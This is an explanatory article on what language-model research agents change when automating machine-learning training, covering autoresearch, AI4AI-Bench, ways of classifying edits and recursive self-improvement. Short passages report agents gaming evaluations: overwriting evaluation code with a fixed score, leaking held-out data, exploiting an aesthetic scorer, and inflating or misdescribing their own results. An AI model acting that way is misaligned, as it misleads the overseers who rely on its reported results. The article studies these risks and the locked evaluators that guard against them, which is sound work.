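# What language-model research agents change when they automate machine learning work

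## What can a research agent change in a machine learning project?

Machine learning produces programs by fitting them to examples instead of having a person write out each step. People who do this work spend much of their time on experiments. They change the code that trains a model, run it, and use the score to decide whether to keep the change. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do this by themselves. A *research agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools to edit code, run machine learning experiments and use the results to choose its next step. Its *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop.

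In the best-known example, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model in March 2026 and left it running for two days. Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and that the same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy called the system autoresearch, and other researchers soon built on it.

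A count such as "20 changes" does not show what the agent changed. Neither does a higher score, since a better learning rate and a new way of learning can both raise it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents try to improve training algorithms, argue that the difference matters because every later training run inherits a better algorithm. Hardware, they argue, limits the gains from faster low-level code, and the finite stock of human text limits the gains from better data. This contrast is slightly overstated, since later runs can also inherit faster code and better data, but it explains why so many researchers now sort agents' edits by kind.

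### How training works

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first. Training adjusts the weights slightly, thousands of times, toward values that give better answers. The simplified Python script below trains a network to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative.

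```
data  = load("reviews")                        # training data
model = Network(layers=6, width=320)           # architecture
rate, steps, batch = 0.001, 10000, 64          # run settings

for step in range(steps):
    x, y = sample(data, batch)                 # reviews and their labels
    p    = model(x)                            # a probability for each label
    loss = mean(-log(p[y]))                    # loss
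    g    = gradient(loss, model.weights)
    model.weights = model.weights - rate * g   # update rule

print(accuracy(model, held_out_reviews))       # evaluation
```

The training data are reviews with the correct labels attached. The architecture sets the shape of the formula, which in this case has six layers, each 320 numbers wide. On each pass through the loop, the script draws 64 reviews, and the network returns a probability for each possible label of each review. The loss is a single number that measures how good those answers are, and it is large when the network gives the correct labels low probabilities. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the update rule moves each weight in the direction that should lower the loss.

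How far it moves depends on the learning rate, one of the *run settings* that a training algorithm takes as given. Others are the batch size, the length of training, and which saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) to keep. The last line is the evaluation, which scores the finished network on reviews the training loop never used. It often uses a different measure from the loss, and here that measure is the share of right answers.

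### The agent's loop

A research agent runs outside such a script and edits it. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent work in a loop. In each round, the agent inspected the current script and earlier results, made one coherent change to the training file, trained for five minutes, and scored the result on held-out data. It kept the change if the score improved and otherwise restored the old file. Each run had about 100 rounds, and the agent could edit only the training file. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces this pattern to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and notes that it applies to any task with a fast metric that a script can compute.

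He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, write the last step as a rule. With P for the current source files, ρ for the agent's patch, m for the score after a run (signed so that higher is better) and ε for a noise margin, it comes to this:

```
keep the patch if   m(P with ρ) − m(P) > ε,   otherwise go back to P
```

The margin allows for the fact that two runs of the same script rarely score exactly the same. The rule is also greedy, so it rejects an edit that helps only in combination with another, such as a deeper network that needs a lower learning rate, when that edit is tried alone.

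Some harnesses search less greedily. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe an agent as a search policy, which picks the candidate solution to work on next, plus a set of operators that modify it. They compared greedy, evolutionary and tree search on a set of past Kaggle data-science competitions, and their best pairing of policy and operators won a medal in 47.7% of attempts, up from a previous best of 39.6%. Memory also affects results. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept a shared log of every hypothesis, code change, score and crash for their agents to read before each proposal. In one task the full system found 16 improvements in 200 trials, compared with 3 in a control run without the log.

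All of these loops rely on quick tests. A *proxy metric* is a score, separate from the final one, that the agent may check during its work, and it can mislead. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for five minutes and again for two hours, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. Five minutes of training is enough to spot a large improvement but too short to rank architectures that perform similarly.

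Automatic search over training methods is much older than these agents, and some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered it. Hyperparameter search tries out values for run settings, and neural architecture search assembles networks from parts that people designed. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, removed those ready-made parts. Their evolutionary search started from empty programs with three functions (set up, predict, learn) and mutated them using 65 operations of roughly high-school mathematics. Good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion even for a trivial task, yet the search found two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started instead from AdamW, a standard update rule, and their search led to a simpler one, Lion, which Google used in its advertising system.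 As a control, they let evolution change only the constants in AdamW, which amounts to hyperparameter search, and the full search beat this control with a quarter of the compute. Evolutionary searches like these mutate code blindly, whereas a language model can draw on the research literature in its training data. That knowledge does not always help. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical search methods outperformed language-model agents on autoresearch when both had to choose from a fixed set of settings.

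### One script, edited at every layer

The lowest layer is systems code, which decides how the hardware carries out the arithmetic. In the film-review script, adding `model = compile(model)` makes each step faster and leaves the results the same, apart from rounding. Such an edit raises the final score only if something else uses the time it saves. In a run by Ning and colleagues, one agent traced a slowdown to the code that computed attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other. Later agents used the saved minutes to train on more text, and the benchmark score rose. However, the logged change affected more than speed, because it also replaced a pattern of mostly short attention windows with full ones, which alters how much text each of the model's layers draws on.

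An agent might edit the training data by dropping very short reviews or adding new ones that another language model wrote. The loop then runs unchanged on the new data. The agent can also edit the run settings by changing a number on the third line, such as lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003. If it edits the architecture, it changes the formula itself, by adding a layer or a gate that lets the network switch off parts of its signal.

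The *learning rule* takes in the loss, the supervision signal (whatever tells the network how good an answer was) and the update rule. The loss in the script, averaged over N reviews, is

```
L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)
```

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the right label yᵢ for review xᵢ. Suppose the agent adds a term that rewards unsure answers:

```
L′ = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)  −  β (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)
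H(pᵢ) = −Σₖ p(k | xᵢ) log p(k | xᵢ)
```

H is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly. The weight β sets how much that counts. Now imagine a turn of phrase that marks a positive review 90 times in 100. The old loss is lowest when the network answers 0.90. With β at 0.5, the new loss is lowest at 0.79. So the edit has moved the target of the whole training run. A lower learning rate changes how quickly and how steadily training approaches the target and leaves the target where it was. (Real networks seldom arrive at the exact minimum, so settings shape the result as well.)

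The agent could also leave the loss alone and replace the update rule. Lion, in the form that Chen and colleagues print, would put these lines in place of the last line of the loop:

```
move = sign(0.9 * m + 0.1 * g)
m    = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * g
model.weights = model.weights - rate * (move + decay * model.weights)
```

Here m is a running average of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so the gradient moves every weight by the same amount, however steep the loss is there. The decay term pulls all weights gently toward zero. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) goes further by letting an agent rewrite the update code during training, along with a second program that computes any statistics the agent chooses to monitor.

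An agent that can edit the evaluation code could replace it with `print(0.99)`. It could also spoil the test without touching that code, by loading the held-out reviews into the training data. This is why Chi and colleagues let agents rewrite the loss, the optimizer, the data pipeline and the schedule but not the evaluation, and why Ning and colleagues compute every score outside the code that agents can edit. Even when the evaluator is locked, an agent's score can still overstate its progress. He and colleagues compared the gains that agents made on their own metric with gains on related tests that the agents couldn't see. After 300 rounds, the agents' own figures overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

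### Why the size of an edit does not settle its kind

The number of lines in an edit doesn't measure how much it changes the way a network learns. The entropy term takes one line, while moving the script into five files with logging, configuration and error handling could take a thousand lines and leave the network learning exactly as before. Chi and colleagues make the same point about agents' submissions, and classify edits by what they touch. Line counts are meaningless in a system like that of *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), where the agent writes a complete training script in every round.

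Agents' edits can also look varied while repeating the same few ideas. He and colleagues found that over 500 rounds, the text of successive accepted edits stayed about as varied as at the start, but the number of distinct ideas behind them fell by 50 to 70%. They estimated the number of ideas by grouping one-sentence descriptions of the edits by meaning.

Many edits are hard to classify by what they touch because they fall between two categories. Network depth, for example, is a number in the script, `layers=6`, and an agent changes it just as it changes the learning rate. In Karpathy's autoresearch, too, a single constant sets the depth, and many other sizes follow from it. But a network with eight layers is a different formula from one with six, and Wijaya counts depth as architecture. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that improve recommendation systems, classifies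 a change to the width of the network's input representation as parameter tuning. Chi and colleagues treat the size of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training attaches to a finished model, as part of how the run goes.

The weight on a loss term is harder still to classify. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 changes one constant, but it also moves the best answer in the film-review example from 0.79 to 0.88, and setting β to zero removes the term. *AutoRL* (2026), which describes a group of agents that look after reinforcement learning runs, counts changes to entropy coefficients as parameter tuning. Chi and colleagues count reweighting a term as a change to the loss. Both are defensible, but an agent that spent its whole session on β would be a tuner under *AutoRL*'s classification and a designer of learning algorithms under Chi and colleagues'.

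Classifications also differ on the update rule. Chi and colleagues treat replacing one optimizer with another as a change to how the model learns, while Tian and colleagues treat it as routine engineering. They disagree partly about novelty. Lion is a different update rule from AdamW, but anyone can now import it from a library, so an agent that does this hasn't invented anything. Tian and colleagues therefore score novelty separately, from 0 for plain tuning to 4 for a fundamental redesign, with a standard optimizer at 2. *AutoRL* reserves the label "learning-rule redesign" for new rules that select or weight gradients.

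A new supervision signal can resemble a change to the data, a change to the loss or a repair. If an agent fixes a grader that had marked right answers wrong, the model learns from a different signal, although no one has designed a new method. *AutoRL* separates such repairs from extensions that add a new reward. If the agent has a stronger model score every answer, the signal is new, but the training data may be unchanged.

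The hardest case to classify in Chi and colleagues' benchmark involves Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The original code trains a language model to play using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same problem against each other. Some agents instead generated puzzles in bulk, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This change adds new data and a new supervision signal, and replaces the training objective. Chi and colleagues allow several labels per submission, which is almost the only accurate way to classify such a submission.

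### Two senses of "explicit objective"

The Sokoban case also shows that people use the phrase "explicit objective" for two different pieces of code. A training loss is an objective in the sense that someone wrote it down and training pushes the network to improve on it. But the finished network is a file of weights, and nothing in that file computes the loss when the network picks a move. Reading the loss shows what training rewarded, but not the rule the finished network uses to decide, which may differ from the loss on positions unlike those in training.

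The other piece of code is a program that makes the choice itself by computing a score. For Sokoban it could be as short as this:

```
def choose(board):
    return max(legal_moves(board),
               key=lambda move: -boxes_off_target(after(board, move)))
```

The function tries every legal move, counts the boxes that would still be off target, and picks the move that leaves the fewest. It plays poorly, because solving a Sokoban puzzle often requires pushing a box away from its target first. But it applies its objective in every decision, so a reader can trace any move back to that objective. Such a function is an *explicit decision rule*, a readable program that makes the choices a trained network might otherwise make when the system is in use.

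The agents that imitated best moves used both a decision rule and a loss. A solver of this general sort, but much better, chose the moves in the training examples, and training with a loss then taught a network to copy them. Once trained, the network plays without the solver. *Project Auto-World* (2026) combines the two differently. A coding agent edits a priority function, a short program that computes a score to guide the making of test problems, while a neural network trains on reasoning problems in the ordinary way. The agent's instructions are to lower the network's accuracy while keeping the function as simple as possible. The agent writes this decision rule but never changes the network's loss.

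### How researchers measure what agents change

Most studies classify the edits that agents make. Chi and colleagues had a language model read each submitted code change and label it using eight families, four about how a run goes and four about how the model learns. They put training data in the second group, although their introduction treats data as a separate level. A submission matched 3.13 families on average, so the labels alone do not show which part of it produced the score. Final submissions also omit everything the agent tried and dropped.

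Tian and colleagues include attempts that the agent later dropped. They split the log of each session at every command that starts a training or evaluation run, and a language model assigns each piece to one of six strategies, three of them engineering and three algorithmic. Forty trials of the learning rate therefore count forty times as much as one new loss, even if the loss is the change kept in the final code. The same agent could appear to do mostly tuning in their tally and to design algorithms in a tally based only on final code. The model that assigned the strategies, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the three models under test, which is not ideal.

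He et al. sorted edits into nine categories by matching keywords in a one-sentence description of each edit, which takes less computation than labeling them with a language model. On 200 edits, these labels agreed closely with a language model's (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But any mistake in the description carries over to both sets of labels, and an agent can misdescribe its own code. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) counts each distinct design once for every component it changes. On one task, all seven of GPT-5.6-Sol's designs changed both the data and the trainer, so they appear in both columns. The same model changed the trainer more often on competition mathematics and the data more often on software repair, so a single task is not enough to show which component a model generally tends to change.

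Counting trials by the agent's assigned role is riskier. Ning and colleagues gave each agent a specialty and found that 157 of 1,197 trials, or 13.1%, came from architecture specialists. They call this a lower bound on architecture changes because other specialists sometimes rewrote the network's structure too. The count also seems to mostly reflect how the researchers divided the labor. Architecture specialists accounted for 11% of trials where architecture was one of ten roles, and 21% in each of the two tasks where it was one of five.

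Another approach is to read the scripts or configuration files that a search leaves behind. Wijaya extracted depth, width, activation function and similar features from the best script of each of 13 runs. This shows where a search ended but little about how it got there. It also assumes that the code follows the settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a long campaign in which a bug made the software silently ignore the configured loss. Anyone reading the files from that period would have recorded a choice of loss that had no effect on training.

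Li also split the variance of the scores by type of choice. He grouped experiments by architecture and measured how much of the total spread in scores lay between the groups and how much within them. This measures how much a choice changed the score, not how often agents made it. If an agent tried one hopeless architecture and then 99 learning rates on a good one, architecture could still explain most of the spread. The result also depends on group sizes. Architecture's share in Li's data fell from 94% to 50% when he made the groups equal in size. Because the experiments are grouped only by architecture, the effect of a new loss function is counted in the spread within groups, along with the effect of the learning rate.

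The last method is to forbid some edits and see what is lost. Wijaya ran one agent that could change anything in the training file and another that could change only run settings, and compared both with the untouched script. Scores were in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better:

```
gain from settings      =  untouched script − settings-only agent
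gain from architecture  =  settings-only agent − free agent
```

This comes closest to a controlled experiment, since both agents use the same model and the same number of trials. But if the restricted agent does better, subtracting its gain from the free agent's gives a negative gain from architecture, and settings account for more than 100% of the total. This can occur even if the architectural ideas were good, because the free agent spreads its 100 trials over a much larger space. The difference therefore combines the effect of architecture edits with the effect of searching that larger space.

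## What do agents change when told to improve a training algorithm?

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents design a better training algorithm or merely run the existing one better. They froze the code of ten research projects and told agents to improve the training algorithm in each. In most submissions with classifiable changes (141 of 263), agents ran the existing algorithm better without changing how the model learns.

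### How the benchmark works

The agent receives a working copy of a project and four hours on one B300, a data-center GPU. It can edit everything in the working folder, launch training runs and check a proxy metric any number of times. It then submits its code changes as a patch. Chi and colleagues apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project and train for up to 12 hours from the original starting point. An evaluator that the agent never sees scores the result. If the run saves several checkpoints, the score is the best of the last three. Because of this rerun, the improvement has to come from the code, and an agent can't submit a model that happened to turn out well during its four hours.

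Chi and colleagues tested six models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, and the three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). They ran most models at five or six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons in text before it acts. They tested each of the resulting 29 configurations on ten tasks, which gave 290 results. The models date from the summer of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

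For each project, the table shows the result of the original ("shipped") algorithm, the best result any configuration reached, and that best result on the benchmark's common scale.

| Task | Shipped method | Final measure | Shipped | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | Fine-tune a small model on programming problems | Share of coding problems solved | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.11 |
| RAGEN | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on Sokoban | Share of puzzles solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
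| OPD | Train a small model to match a teacher model | Share of competition math answers right | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.12 |
| BTRM | Train a model to judge which of two answers is better | Accuracy (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Train a chat model on preferred and rejected answers | Share of prompts followed exactly | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.41 |
| DDPO | Reinforcement learning on an image generator | Aesthetic score from a fixed model | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
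| NPO | Make a model forget chosen material | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| DiGress | Train a generator of molecules | Misfit to held-out molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| Model Soup | Average the weights of 72 image classifiers | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.14 |
| OWL | Delete about 70% of a language model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

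The large gains come from four tasks: Sokoban, the image generator, the chat model and OWL, the pruning task. On the image task, the agent trains against the same aesthetic scorer that sets the final score, so a very high score may partly reflect images that exploit the scorer. Chi and colleagues also report how well the images match their prompts and how much they differ from one another, which helps to detect such exploitation. On half of the tasks, no configuration scored above 0.2.

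### How the score works

The ten measures have different units, so Chi and colleagues map each onto a scale where 0 is an uninformative model, 0.1 is the shipped algorithm and 1.0 is the best value the measure allows. With x for the agent's result, b for the shipped result, x* for the best possible value and x₀ for the uninformative one, the score is

```
if x beats b:      score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(b))
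if b beats x:      score = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ(x₀)) / (φ(b) − φ(x₀))
```

The function φ puts every measure on a scale where higher is better. It is x itself on eight tasks, −x for the molecule task and −log x for pruning. (For those last two, an uninformative model's result is infinite, and the reported scores below 0.1 fit the simple ratio 0.1 × b/x.)

The pruning task shows how the formula works. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that it always predicted the next word with certainty. The shipped method leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and the best agents brought it down to 13.0:

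```
distance closed = (log 53.4 − log 13.0) / (log 53.4 − log 1)
                = 1.41 / 3.98  =  0.355
score           = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.355  =  0.42
```

On a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, the same result would have closed 77% of the distance and scored 0.79. The logarithmic scale is reasonable because lowering perplexity from 14 to 13 is much harder than lowering it from 53 to 52, but the scores depend a good deal on the choice of scale.

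The mean over all 29 configurations was 0.166. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is about 17% of the way from the shipped algorithms to the optimum. This percentage understates the agents' progress because several of the optima are out of reach. No model predicts ordinary English with certainty, and an average of 72 classifiers that each get about 70% of images right probably can't get them all right. The comparison with the shipped algorithm is more informative. In about 120 of the 290 cells (one configuration on one task), the agent's result was worse than that of the code it started from. In 19 of these, the agent produced no usable model. About three quarters of the others scored between 0.09 and 0.1, many so close to the shipped result that a second run could reverse the order.

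The scale is also asymmetric. A complete failure scores 0.1 points lower than leaving the code alone, while a complete success scores 0.9 points higher. Averages therefore favor bold edits that occasionally work very well over cautious edits that never do much harm.

### What the agents changed

A language model sorted the submitted patches into eight families. Four concern how training is run: how long it lasts and how often it saves, hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which checkpoint to keep, and how many trainable weights to attach and where. The other four concern how the trained model learns: the loss, the supervision signal, the update rule and the training data. The classification leaves out Kimi K3, so it covers 280 submissions. Of those, 17 contained no change that the labeling model could classify.

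Of the other 263 submissions, 253 (96.2%) changed how long the model trains or how often it saves. Among the other families of changes counted separately, 87 submissions (33.1%) changed the loss, 66 (25.1%) the supervision signal and 21 (8.0%) the training data. Submissions matched an average of 3.13 families each, or about 823 matches in all, which leaves about 396 for hyperparameters, checkpoint choice, added capacity and the update rule combined. In total, 122 submissions (46.4%) changed at least one thing on the learning side.

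The 96.2% figure is weak evidence of what agents prefer, because the instructions practically required that change. Agents had to submit a recipe that would make good use of the 12-hour rerun, but the Sokoban code they were given, for example, finishes training in 46 minutes. Agents that followed the instructions therefore had to lengthen the run, whatever else they changed. At least 112 of the 122 submissions that changed how the model learns also changed the length of training or the saving of checkpoints, so their scores reflect both kinds of change.

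The 141 submissions that changed only how training was run are harder to explain, because agents were also allowed to change how the model learns. The Sokoban instructions describe GRPO as a reference method that agents need not keep, and list objectives, reward shaping and the construction of training puzzles among the things they may change.

Counting data as part of learning makes only a modest difference. Even if the 21 submissions that changed the data changed nothing else on the learning side, leaving them out would lower the total only from 122 to 101, or 38% of submissions. The treatment of the learning rate could matter more. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) presents new results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of how quickly training algorithms work. Entrants may write only five functions, which update the weights, set up the optimizer, choose the data for each batch,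 set the batch size and prepare the model for evaluation. The optimizer setup can include a learning-rate schedule, so the schedule is part of the training algorithm in AlgoPerf, whereas Chi and colleagues put the learning rate on the run side. By AlgoPerf's definition, some of the 141 agents probably did change the training algorithm. AlgoPerf also has no separate function for a new loss, which was the most common learning-side change counted separately in AI4AI-Bench.

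### Do changes to learning score higher?

Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that changed only the run. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the gap comes from Sokoban, where a few agents found a method that solved every puzzle. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, and the gap is about half as large.

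Chi and colleagues caution that this is not a randomized comparison. Stronger models changed the learning procedure more often, and they might also have scored higher with run-side edits alone. But the higher scores appeared within four of the five classified models, so differences in model strength are less likely to explain the whole gap.

Differences between the tasks could also produce a gap. In the pruning task, 25 of the 29 configurations cut perplexity from 53.4 to below 30, while in the task that fine-tunes a model on programming problems, almost nothing helped. If agents changed the learning procedure more often where there was more to gain, learning-side edits would score higher on average even if they were no better than run-side edits on any given task. Leaving out Sokoban removes one such task but still pools the other nine. Comparing the two kinds of submission within each task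 would be a better test, though with 28 submissions per task the samples would be small. The lopsided scale probably also widens the gap, since a change to the loss or the supervision signal can fail badly or succeed completely.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning agents to change either run settings or how the model learns, as Wijaya did when he confined one agent to run settings. Without such an experiment, we can conclude only that nearly all the largest improvements in this benchmark probably involved a change to how the model learns, and that many such changes made little or no improvement.

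### What more reasoning effort changes

The researchers set the level of reasoning effort and left the agents to choose between run-side and learning-side edits. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns was 8% at the lowest effort level and 39%, 33%, 49%, 65% and 64% at successively higher levels. Chi and colleagues report that agents adjusted budgets, logging and optimizer settings at low effort, and worked on objectives, learning rules and supervision at high effort.

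The rise from 8% to 64% somewhat overstates the effect. Only the three GPT-5.6 models have the lowest setting, and they made at most 30 submissions there, so a share of 8.0% must be 2 out of 25. All five classified models appear at every higher level, and the share rises from 39% at the second level to 64% at the highest. That is still a substantial change for a setting that gives the agent no new information about the task.

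Agents also did more work at higher effort. Among the GPT-5.6 models, which ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, the median configuration went from 4 to 16 evaluations in its four hours, and from 18 to 246 edited lines. The median cost of a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. However, models that cost more did not always score higher. Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its median configuration cost $181 for all ten tasks, less than half the median for Sol.

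Mean scores rose with effort from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort raises scores by getting agents to attempt changes to the learning procedure, but does little to improve those attempts. The scores of individual configurations complicate this conclusion. For the GPT-5.6 models, the average rose at every step, from 0.094 to 0.204, but more than half of that rise came from Sokoban, where Sol and Terra solved nearly every puzzle at the highest setting. Without Sokoban, the average rose from 0.097 to 0.153. A smaller part of the rise came from fewer agents failing to deliver anything usable, which produced zeros in six of the 30 GPT-5.6 results at the lowest setting and one of 30 at the highest. If those agents had returned the original code unchanged, the rise would have been about 15% smaller.

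The two Claude models did not improve steadily across their five settings, and their joint average was 0.19 at both the lowest and the highest. Opus 5 solved every Sokoban puzzle at its three lower settings but only 21% and 23% of them at the two highest. On the other nine tasks, its average was best at the highest setting. These curves are a rough guide at best, because each model attempted each task only once per setting, and having or missing a single idea can change a model's average by almost 0.1.

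### Three submissions that redefined the task

Chi and colleagues single out three submissions in which the agent replaced the method it had been given with a different kind of method.

The pruning task starts from OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights. The shipped code scores the weights, deletes about 70% of them in one pass and stops. One agent turned this into a three-stage pipeline. It first used a different rule to choose which weights to keep, and adjusted those weights. It then used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, layer by layer. Finally, it distilled the whole network for 666 steps while keeping the deleted weights at zero. Perplexity fell from 53.4 to just over 13.

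The shipped method has no training loop, so the agent added a complete learning rule. The imitation loss, the teacher's outputs and the AdamW optimizer are all standard techniques, but they were new to this project. Part of the improvement presumably comes from extra computation, since the agent's version trains the network, whereas the original makes a single pass over it. The agent's first attempt gave a perplexity of 572. It traced the problem to code that overwrote the input to the first layer, so the pruning step used activations from layer 31 instead.

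In the averaging task, the shipped code takes 72 versions of an image classifier and gives each the same weight in the average. One agent began by building a faster way to test alternatives. It packed the relevant numbers from all 72 models into one matrix in GPU memory and kept the preprocessed test images there too. Testing a set of averaging weights then took 0.38 seconds, compared with roughly 190 before. With this tool it compared five methods:

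| Method | Accuracy on the agent's test |
|---|---|
| Equal weights (the shipped method) | 0.6880 |
| Best single model | 0.6935 |
| Average of the most accurate models | 0.6945 |
| Averaging weights learned by gradient descent | 0.7020 |
| Greedy selection, adding models one at a time | 0.7025 |

The fast test is a systems change that affected only how quickly the agent could experiment. Learning the averaging weights is a change to the learning rule. It replaces a fixed formula with a loss (cross-entropy, as in the film-review script) and an update rule (Adam, a standard optimizer). But greedy selection, which needs no gradients, did just as well. The two methods' scores differed by only one image on the 2,000-image proxy test, so the agent's own measurements give no reason to prefer learning the weights over a simple search.

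The Sokoban submissions dropped GRPO and trained the model to imitate a solver's best moves. The model solved 60 of the 512 test puzzles before any training and 87 after training with the original algorithm, while the best submissions solved all 512. One agent also used DAgger, an older imitation method. A model trained only on a solver's own games has no examples of what to do after a mistake, because the solver makes none. In DAgger, the model plays, the solver supplies the right move in every position the model reaches, and those positions are added to the training data. Switching to imitation replaced the data, the supervision signal and the objective, but may well have left the update rule unchanged, since imitation and reinforcement learning can use the same optimizer.

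In all three cases, the agent first built or found a way to see what was going wrong: a solver that showed what a perfect player could do, a test 500 times faster than the original, and a trace showing which layer's activations the code had overwritten. Chi and colleagues think this kind of diagnosis separates submissions that change the learning procedure from those that don't, and they found it rare. They also acknowledge that the methods themselves were familiar, and write that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one."

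### Do only algorithmic gains compound?

Chi and colleagues care about this distinction because of recursive self-improvement, the idea that each generation of AI systems could improve the process used to build the next. They argue that this depends on better training algorithms, which can be used in every later run, because hardware limits the gains from faster code and the amount of human-written text limits the gains from better data. Repeated training on text written by other models can also make models worse.

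The hardware part of the argument is easiest to check with a little arithmetic. Suppose that the useful computation in a training run is

```
E = H × s × a
```

where H is the most arithmetic the hardware could do in the time available, s is the fraction of it that the code really uses, and a is how much the algorithm learns from each operation, with today's algorithm at 1. If s is 0.4, perfect systems code would raise E by a factor of 2.5 and no further, whereas a has no known ceiling. But doubling s helps every later run exactly as much as doubling a, and either gain could help to produce an agent that finds the next improvement. So the sound part of the argument is that systems gains run out on a given machine. It doesn't follow that they fail to compound before they do, and better hardware raises the limit.

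The argument about data is weaker, and the benchmark's most successful case counts against it. The agents that solved Sokoban used puzzles they generated and moves that a solver labeled. They needed no human text, and the labels were correct by construction, so the model was unlikely to learn from its own errors. Wherever a program can produce problems and check the answers, the supply of good training data is limited mainly by computation. That covers much of mathematics and programming, but not tasks like persuasive writing. Chi and colleagues themselves observe that assembling data is among the most effective ways to improve results in PostTrainBench, where agents may change anything about how a finished base model is trained further.

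*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a loop that improves a language model through data, even on tasks without checkable answers. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, proposes workflows in which several agents divide up a task, runs them and evaluates the results itself. It then trains on records of that work with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the improved model searches for better workflows in the next cycle. After two cycles, performance per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four benchmarks. Gains carry over between cycles through data and workflows, without a new loss or update rule. Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue. AI4AI-Bench has no second round, so it can't show this for its algorithmic improvements either.

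A better algorithm helps "every later run" only if it works on other models and other problems, but AI4AI-Bench scores each submission on the same model and task that the agent worked on. Imitating a Sokoban solver does not help train a chat model, and good averaging weights for 72 particular classifiers are useless for any others. AlgoPerf is stricter, because a submission has to work across different training problems and may adapt only the batch size to each. An agent that did well under that rule would be better evidence for the kind of progress Chi and colleagues have in mind.

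There is little broader evidence for compounding at any layer. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies have not yet shown that this improvement reliably accelerates. Wen also notes that running an optimization loop many times is not enough to count as recursive improvement, because the loop may never get better at finding improvements.

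Newer models do somewhat better but are still weak at improving pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from across AI development, including data selection, architecture design and faster inference. Each submission's score was the share of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result that it closed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 17% on AI4AI-Bench because the tasks differ too much. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. An improvement to pre-training would carry over to everything that developers later build on the model.

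## Do agents that edit a training script tune it or redesign it?

In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent has a much smaller job than in AI4AI-Bench. It edits one short training script and gets five minutes to test each edit. When the agent chose its own changes, it mostly tuned the script. In a later round, Karpathy told it to look for ideas in another project, and it then added new parts to the network that people had already built there.

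### One file, five minutes, one score

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, the project's public code, divides the work among three files:

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare.py` | Training text, tokenizer, evaluation | Nobody |
| `train.py` | Network, optimizer, training loop | The agent |
| `program.md` | Instructions in plain English | The human |

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. In `train.py` the agent may change anything. Every run stops after five minutes, so the agent gets through about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is bits per byte on held-out text:

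```
bits per byte = Σ −log₂ p(next token) / bytes of text
```

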